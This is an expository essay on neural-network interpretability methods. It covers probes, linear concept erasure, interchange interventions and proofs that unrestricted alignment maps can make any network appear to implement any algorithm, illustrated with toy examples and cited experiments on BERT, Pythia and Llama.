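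A strong probe's failure is inconclusive if its training didn't find the right decoder, as can happen with parities and encrypted values. The network's later layers have an advantage over the probe because they were trained together with the earlier layers, usually on far more data.

The computation that follows a representation can also extend beyond the remaining layers. A language model that writes out its reasoning runs its layers again for every new token, and each run can use activations from earlier tokens. D includes all these runs, so a probe the size of the remaining layers may be far too weak for its failure to rule out that the network uses the information.

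Probes also often receive only part of what the later layers receive. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the activations at the objects' positions, yet replacing those activations changed the models' answers. This could happen if each position contributes something to the count and later layers combine the contributions. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the activations at these positions, but replacing them no longer changed the answers.

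Finally, the network may use something that usually accompanies the property. Yetman discusses an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes on a LLaMA model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Accuracy on six datasets was between 72 and 97 per cent, but it fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, for some probes to below chance. The probes had probably learned a quantity that correlates with truth in plain statements but not in negated ones. If the model also relies on that quantity, a failed search for truth in its activations would miss what drives its answers. Networks do take such shortcuts. In a study Yetman cites, BERT tended to judge that a premise implied any hypothesis made up of the premise's words.

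### A probe built like the network's own components

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have exactly the same architecture as the component that would extract the information. This removes some of the guesswork about how powerful the probe should be. The right probe then depends on the component, and for a final layer that computes weighted sums, it is a linear probe. Two years earlier, several of the same researchers had recommended the most accurate probe available, whatever its form.

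They applied the principle to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that combine information from different words. A head has two tables of learned weights, K and Q. It gives each pair of words, with activations rᵢ and rⱼ, the score

(K rᵢ) · (Q rⱼ).

For each word i, the head then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The probe does the same, but with its own K and Q, trained to predict the sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The probe computes a tree's probability by multiplying the weights on the tree's links, then dividing by the sum of these products over all possible trees.

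The researchers estimated that an English sentence carries an average of 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree, equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 billion equally likely trees. The probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT's seventh layer, leaving the equivalent of a choice among about nine. It extracted 25.5 and 27.7 bits from the best layers of two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. It couldn't extract most of the tree from an untrained network's activations. A slightly more restricted probe, in which K and Q had to be equal, extracted at most 23 bits from the trained models, so it missed about 5 bits that an attention head could extract.

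Pimentel and colleagues then checked whether BERT's own heads compute anything like these trees, and found none whose weights strongly resembled one. BERT may still use syntax, since each head might handle only some of the links. The experiment shows only that BERT's heads could extract most of the tree.

The researchers describe their measure as an upper limit on what the component actually extracts. Strictly, the best possible probe of that form sets this limit. A trained probe may do worse, so the measured figure can be lower than the true limit. The limit for one head also doesn't apply to several heads or layers working together.

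### Information that linear methods miss

A 2026 puzzle for people learning interpretability features a small network that uses a property a linear probe can't find. The network receives 384 numbers that summarise a short text and reports eight properties of the text, such as whether it is a question or mentions food, with more than 95 per cent accuracy. One solver trained a linear probe and a small neural network probe for each property on the 64 activations after the second layer. For seven properties, both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995. For "mentions a country", the linear probe's AUROC was 0.487, roughly chance, and the neural probe's was 0.987.

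The network had stored country along the same direction as food. Let p be the weighted sum that a linear probe uses to detect food, shifted so that its threshold is 0. Simplified, the code looks like this:

| p | Mentions food | Mentions a country |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | No | No |
| −1 | No | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |

The sign of p gives food, and its distance from zero gives country. No single threshold on p separates the two middle rows from the outer two. But a later layer can compute the distance from zero, r(p) + r(−p), with only two units. In the real network, the square of this weighted sum alone predicted country with an AUROC of 0.976. Food and country were almost exactly independent in the data, so the network wasn't using a correlation between them.

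The network reports countries correctly, so its later layers must use this information. Anyone who trusted the linear probe would have concluded that the information was missing. It is less clear how often such codes arise on their own. The solver suggests that networks use them to save space, but 64 activations have plenty of room for eight separate directions, and the puzzle's designers may have arranged the code deliberately. The solver also produced a similar code deliberately by training a network to defeat a linear probe for country. The linear probe then had an AUROC of 0.519, compared with 0.974 for a neural probe.

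Lack of space better explains the onion representations in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols one at a time and then repeat them, so after the last symbol a single list of activations has to hold the whole sequence. The largest networks give each position in the sequence its own directions. In the smallest networks, the gates that control how much of each new symbol enters the list close gradually, so each position has its own scale.

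The number 7.35 holds the digits 7, 3 and 5 in a similar way. Isolating the 5 requires identifying and subtracting the 7 and then the 0.3, and multiplying the number by a constant won't isolate it. The name "onion" refers to peeling off the digits one at a time like this.

Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses about the code. For each, they edited the activations as if to replace symbols in the stored sequence, then checked whether the network repeated the edited sequence exactly. The table gives the share of successes by number of activations:

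| Assumed code | 48 | 64 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own directions for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Own directions for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Own scale for each position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

These figures are for edits, so we can't use them to tell how accurate a linear probe would be. The zeros are still informative, because the same search for directions succeeded on equally small networks that generated their output differently. The smallest network repeats 95 per cent of sequences correctly, so its nonlinear steps can evidently use a code that the linear edits missed.

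### When do activations represent a property?

Philosophers of cognitive science use the word "representation" more narrowly than machine learning researchers do. They mean an internal state that stands for something and helps explain what a system does. Two of these philosophers have worked out what conditions a language model must meet to have representations in this sense.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: they carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

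Harding tests whether activations carry information about a property by looking for a probe that can decode it. To test whether the system uses that information, researchers reduce how much of it is available to the later layers, leave the activations otherwise unchanged, and see whether the system does its task worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The change has to make every plausible stand-in less certain about the property. Which probes are plausible is an open question, though Harding says they should reflect the later layers' form, as the architectural bottleneck principle also requires. Leaving everything else unchanged is also hard, because the same activations carry information about other properties.

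Misrepresentation matters to Harding because it can explain a model's mistakes. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if activations can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

Yetman gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature, without claiming that each is necessary. The conditions are that the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions for someone who navigates with it. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the navigator does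 nothing related to ink.

Yetman rejects the requirement that a representation be capable of error, because accuracy alone doesn't explain success or failure. A driver who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while one who stays on the highways can do well with a map that is wrong about all the other roads. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to one task at a time, whereas a map helps with any route through the city.

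Yetman takes the success of a carefully chosen small probe to show that the network can exploit the information. This is reasonable if "can" means that layers of that form could exploit it with suitable weights. In the x² example, a linear probe recovers the sign of x, but the later layers cannot exploit it with their actual weights.

Both accounts concern states inside a larger system, while the three 3SAT boxes only print an output. To apply the criteria, we can attach a machine that reads the output and sets one switch per variable, with the task of making the formula true. Suppose every formula has exactly one solution:

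| Arrangement | Hewitt's test for knowledge | Harding's criteria | Yetman's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold box, no machine | Passes | Not met | Not met |
| Gold box with machine | Passes | Met | Met |
| Unk box, machine has the right code | Passes | Met | Met |
| Unk box, machine has the code reversed | Passes | Not met | Met |
| Id box with machine | Fails | Not met | Not met |

Hewitt's test measures only whether the output makes the solution easier to predict, so it gives the same result with or without the machine. The other two accounts require something to use the output. They differ when the machine has the code reversed and sets every switch the wrong way. The machine fails at its task because of the information it receives, and removing that information wouldn't make it do worse, so this case doesn't meet Harding's criterion of use. Yetman's conditions allow for reliable failure,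 as with the driver who misaligns the map.

The number in the id box determines the solution, so the number meets Yetman's condition on information. It fails Harding's test for information because nobody can find a successful probe, and it fails Yetman's second condition because the machine can't exploit it. A machine that could look up the formula and solve it could set the switches, but it would be using the number to identify the formula and computing the solution itself.

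## Can interventions show that a property is used?

Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by changing the activations that encode it and checking whether the output changes. The intervention can remove the property or give it the value it has for a different input.

### Erasing what a linear probe can read

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations, then removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes on what was left until linear probes did no better than guessing the most common label. They then tested how well the rest of BERT predicted words from the edited activations.

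Removing any direction can harm a model's predictions, and erasing a property with many labels meant removing hundreds of BERT's 768 directions. The researchers therefore removed the same number of random directions as a control. Erasing part-of-speech information harmed word prediction far more than this control did. Erasing information about where phrases begin and end made little difference, although a probe could extract it accurately. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on a property.

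The repeated procedure removes more than necessary. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the smallest edit, in average squared distance, after which no linear probe can beat a constant prediction. For a property with two values, this edit removes a single direction.

LEACE edits the activations so that their average is the same for every value of the property. A linear probe's average score on the edited activations is then also the same for every value. Log loss curves upwards, as in the XOR example, so the probe's average loss on the examples with any one value is at least the loss at that average score. The probe therefore can't beat one that gives every example that score. This guarantee is exact for the data used to calculate the averages and approximate for new data.

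LEACE's guarantee also covers only linear probes. Suppose a property y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a layer has two activations, u and v. Let u equal y. Let v be 1 or −1 at random when y is 0, and 3 or −3 at random when y is 1. LEACE replaces u with its average, 1/2, and leaves v alone, because v averages 0 for both values of y. A linear probe trained on the result learns nothing about y, but a later layer can still recover y from the absolute value of v, which is 1 when y is 0 and 3 when y is 1.

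The small network that detects whether a text mentions a country relies on a code like v. In the simplified version of that code, the average is 0 whether or not the text mentions a country, so LEACE would change nothing and the network would still detect countries correctly. If linear erasure doesn't affect the output, we can conclude only that the network doesn't need the part that a linear probe could read.

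Erasure also usually leaves mutual information unchanged, because deleting one direction out of several thousand will rarely make two prompts' activations identical.

A change in the output can be misleading too, because erasing one property also removes part of whatever correlates with it. If the nouns in the data are longer than the verbs, erasing part of speech removes some information about word length, and the network may have been using word length instead.

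### Swapping activations between inputs

A more specific test is to give the property a new value and check whether the output matches what it would be if the network were following a particular algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses the example of hierarchical equality, a task with two pairs of objects in which the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then checks whether the two results agree.

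Suppose this algorithm receives a base input in which only the second pair differs, so the answer is "no". In another input, the source, the first pair differs. If we overwrite the base's result for the first pair with the source's, the algorithm proceeds as if both pairs differed and answers "yes".

To do the same to a network, we need to know where it keeps the result for the first pair. Let d₁ be 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs, and define d₂ in the same way for the second pair. Suppose a layer has the activations u = d₁ + d₂ and v = d₁ − d₂, and the next step answers "yes" if v is 0. Neither activation holds d₁ on its own, but the function

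φ(u, v) = ((u + v)/2, (u − v)/2)

turns them into d₁ and d₂. This is an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes a network's activations as the variables of a proposed algorithm.

An interchange intervention applies φ to the activations for two inputs, a base and a source, copies the source's d₁ into the base, and converts the result back into activations. Suppose the base has d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1, so that u = 1 and v = −1, and the source has d₁ = 1. After the copy, the base has d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 1, which gives u = 2 and v = 0. The network continues from these activations and answers "yes", as the algorithm predicts.

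Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If all combinations of d₁ and d₂ are equally likely in the base and the source, the example gives:

| What we copy from the source | Interchange-intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| u | 50% |
| v | 50% |
| d₁, using φ | 100% |

Copying u never changes the answer, and copying v replaces the base's answer with the source's. Each result matches the algorithm's half the time by chance.

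For a real network, researchers have to find the map. In distributed alignment search, they choose a family of maps, usually rotations, and train one by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. High accuracy on new swaps counts as evidence that the network implements the algorithm. This framework, causal abstraction, seems to avoid the main weakness of probing, because the network's own later layers have to respond correctly.

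### A map from any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that high accuracy means nothing if researchers allow every invertible map. Given any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions, some map makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts. The assumptions are:

1. One can list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
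2. Every layer preserves the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it, with no other answer tied for first place.
4. The network has a separate place for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and some room to spare in every layer.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

The second assumption is realistic for language models, given the results on injectivity. Sutter and colleagues prove a version of it for transformers with random initial weights and unlimited precision. The third assumption can fail, because some language models may have tokens they can never rank first, but in practice models seem able to rank nearly any token first.

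The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one layer and one variable. We can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Since the layer preserves the input, a map can assign the coordinates (n, n) to the activations for input n. Either coordinate identifies the input, so the first, which stands for the algorithm's variable, determines what value that variable should have.

Copying the first coordinate from input 8 into input 5 gives (8, 5), which no input produces, so we can define the map to send this pair to any unused activations. We choose activations from which the later layers give the algorithm's answer for base 5 and source 8. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. A small enough change to them doesn't affect the answer, so there are uncountably many. There are only countably many possible swaps, so some suitable activations are always unused. The full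 proof applies this construction layer by layer, using the spare room to carry forward information about earlier variables.

The pair (n, n) is the id box's number written twice, and the rest of the map is a table with an entry for each swap. For a million inputs, the table would have almost a trillion entries. The map determines the answer for every swap except those where the base and the source are the same input. The network determines the answer for those, which is why the fifth assumption is necessary.

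### Random networks that pass the test

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing power on small networks and language models. The least powerful selected individual activations, the next was a rotation-like linear map, and the most powerful was an invertible neural network with several layers.

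The first task was hierarchical equality, in which each object was a list of four numbers. A small trained network solved it almost perfectly. With linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy for the two equality results was high in the early layers but fell sharply in the third, which suggested that the network had stored the results in a particular place. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer appeared to be stored in a particular place.

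They then tried networks with random initial weights, which had learned nothing about the task. The most powerful map still achieved over 80 per cent accuracy. As training progressed, the accuracy of simpler maps rose to a similar level. For one algorithm, which stored the whole first object instead of a comparison, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the network's activations did identify the object but that the map was too small to use this information.

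The second task was indirect object identification. A language model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and must continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it answers with the other person.

The models came from Pythia, a family released in 2023 for research on training. Those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, while those with 31 million and 70 million didn't. With a nonlinear map, accuracy reached 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size. After training, it fell on the two smaller models, possibly because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions.

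The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. How early a map succeeded depended on its power:

| Map | Interchange-intervention accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Rises roughly with the model's own accuracy, nearly perfect only at the end |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | High for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
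| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect from the start |

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the random models. Its proof still suggests why they can pass the tests. When the tests swap activations between different inputs, a powerful map can determine the answer itself.

The eight-layer map gives the same result before and after training, so its score is not evidence of what the model learned. The full table shows that training reduced how much computation the map has to do, much as a useful layer reduces how much a probe has to do.

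### What the map contributes

Powerful maps bring back the problem with the 3SAT boxes. Imagine a network whose first layer only copies a formula with one solution, while its later layers solve the formula and report the value of x₁. The proposed algorithm solves the formula, stores the whole solution in a variable and then reports the value of x₁. If the network meets the five assumptions, some map makes the first layer appear to store the solution. But that layer holds only the formula, so the map must contain the solutions or find them.

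An unrestricted map, like an unrestricted probe, can do all the computation itself, so the network may have done none of it.

Philosophers have debated a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed. One could then claim that a waterfall plays chess, given a suitable way to encode positions in the water and read moves from its later state.

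In the essay that discusses the two primes, Aaronson also asks how much computation the waterfall's encoding and decoding take. He conjectures that any chess program that uses a waterfall could be replaced with an equally good one that needs about as much time and memory but no waterfall. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, however we interpret its states.

Researchers can also test an alignment map by checking whether it works as well on a randomly initialized network. The most powerful map in the Pythia experiments does, so it gives no more reason to think that the trained model implements the algorithm than that the random one does.

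According to Geiger and colleagues, many people expected causal requirements to block the philosophical argument. For example, the philosopher David Chalmers required the parts of a system to reproduce the causal relations between the parts of the computation. An interchange intervention tests this kind of requirement, and the theorem shows that a network can meet it trivially. Geiger and colleagues also say that the necessary maps were strikingly hard to find in practice. The maps were hard to find for the algorithm that stored the first object, but not for the equality results or the task with names.

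### Restricting the map

The most direct reply is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps had low accuracy on the random model and succeeded at about the time the model learned the task, as a good test should. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour linear maps, but that they can't justify the preference formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

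The restriction would also cause us to miss some real mechanisms, such as the onion representations in small recurrent networks. This may matter less for large language models, since Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained language model in which researchers had shown that a causal variable was encoded nonlinearly.

For hard 3SAT formulas, a much looser limit would be enough: the map only has to be fast. If no fast algorithm can solve the formulas, a fast map can't either, whether or not it is linear, unless it has stored the solutions. So a fast map that succeeds on new formulas must be using computation the network did. Equality and the order of two names are so easy to compute that only a very tight limit prevents the map from computing them itself.

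But even linear maps can make a network appear to use a property that it ignores, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. Their first example is an imaginary rule that no competent English model follows. Under this rule, the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, as in "the man is" but "the woman are".

Suppose a layer has an activation g that is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and no later step uses it. The model writes "are" if another activation, s, is positive and "is" if s is negative, and s is −1 for every singular subject. We can also describe the two activations by p = g and q = s − g. This linear map is invertible, since g = p and s = p + q.

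A sentence about a man has p = −1 and q = 0, and one about a woman has p = 1. Copying p from the woman's sentence into the man's gives p = 1 and q = 0, so s becomes 1 and the model writes "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb because the map connects g to s, although the later layers ignore g. If g were −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1, a 45-degree rotation would produce the same effect, so the usual restriction to rotations doesn't rule out such features. *Parasite Features* proves general versions of this result for linear maps and, under stricter conditions, for rotations.

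The paper's second example is the carry in addition, a feature that researchers might really propose. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, because 7 + 4 is more than 9. If a model stores this carry as a variable, copying in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had used rotations and failed to find the variable in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers added a linear transformation of just two coordinates after the rotation, and the copying then worked well in several layers.

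The researchers looked more closely at layer 20, where the swaps worked best. In the two-dimensional space they had found with the map, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one. The direction that shifted the model's answer by ten was perpendicular to it. The researchers had good reason to think that a model uses grammatical number to choose its verbs. For that property, the corresponding directions were not perpendicular, and each input already lay in the region that produces the matching verb form.

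They also erased the two-dimensional space. The model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while erasing random two-dimensional spaces left it at 99.1 per cent on average. The model therefore barely needs the space through which the swaps control its answers, which the swaps alone had not shown. This evidence isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, and Llama may still represent the carry in another form.

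The carry example fails for a different reason from the maps on random networks. Llama itself distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without one, and its later layers can shift an answer by ten. The map only links the two, which takes almost no computation, so limiting how much computation the map can use can't prevent the failure.

Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in 2024, in which one direction separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output, while another affects the output but is inactive on real inputs. Wu and colleagues replied that a map isn't wrong just because it uses a direction that later layers don't use, since a genuine representation may partly overlap with such directions. *Parasite Features* doesn't rely on inactive directions. In the gender example, s = 1 is an ordinary value for a sentence with a plural subject, so checking whether the edited activations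 look natural might not reveal the problem.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses the requirement that each concept have its own group of learned coordinates, and that intervening on the group correspond to intervening on the concept. This requirement alone can't exclude the lookup maps, because they satisfy a version of it restricted to the values that real inputs produce.

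### Demanding that the map generalise

Another reply is to judge a map by how well it predicts behaviour in new situations. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some invertible map, however contrived, connects the two, but they say that not every such implementation explains something.

They illustrate this with a circuit for hierarchical equality that compares the first pair, never uses the result, and computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. An invertible map can re-describe this circuit as one that compares each pair and then combines the results. By their definition, the circuit implements that algorithm, even though it ignores the first comparison. Changing the first comparison's value in the re-described circuit requires rewriting part of the original.

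They think an algorithm that explains a system well should help to predict what the system does with unfamiliar inputs. For example, a child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should also be able to solve it with arrows, once they can tell up from down. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a language model's behaviour on changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

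The lookup map in the proof fails this test because it has no entries for inputs outside its table. The maps trained on language models also failed a version of it, with low accuracy when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names not used in training. This is good evidence that those maps had learned facts about particular names rather than a general mechanism.

An ordinary held-out test set is too weak, because the result depends on how new the test inputs are. The same kinds of map did well on unseen examples with familiar names, and the trained map for the carry succeeded on sums it was not trained on.

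Even a demanding test of generalisation can't show whether the network or the map computes the answer. Such a test rules out maps that memorise, but a map containing a short program for solving 3SAT would succeed on formulas of every kind, given enough time, even if the network supplied only a copy of the formula.

### Accuracy against complexity

Researchers can report how accuracy changes as the map becomes more complex, instead of fixing one family of maps. A map that needs eight nonlinear layers would then be weaker evidence than a linear map with the same accuracy. Sutter and colleagues point out that this revives the dispute over probes, which produced control tasks, description length and several other measures but no agreement. There is no principled way to decide how much added accuracy justifies an extra layer.

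Comparing the trained network with an untrained one avoids part of this difficulty, because it holds the map's complexity fixed. If the same family of maps does much better on the trained network, the improvement must come from changes that training made to the activations, the later layers or both.

Comparing a trained model with a random one wouldn't necessarily expose a parasite feature. The trained model separates inputs and steers its answers better, so a linear map between the two could work better there even if the network doesn't use the feature. Researchers would still need to erase the directions the map found, as in the carry experiment, and check whether the network can still do the task.
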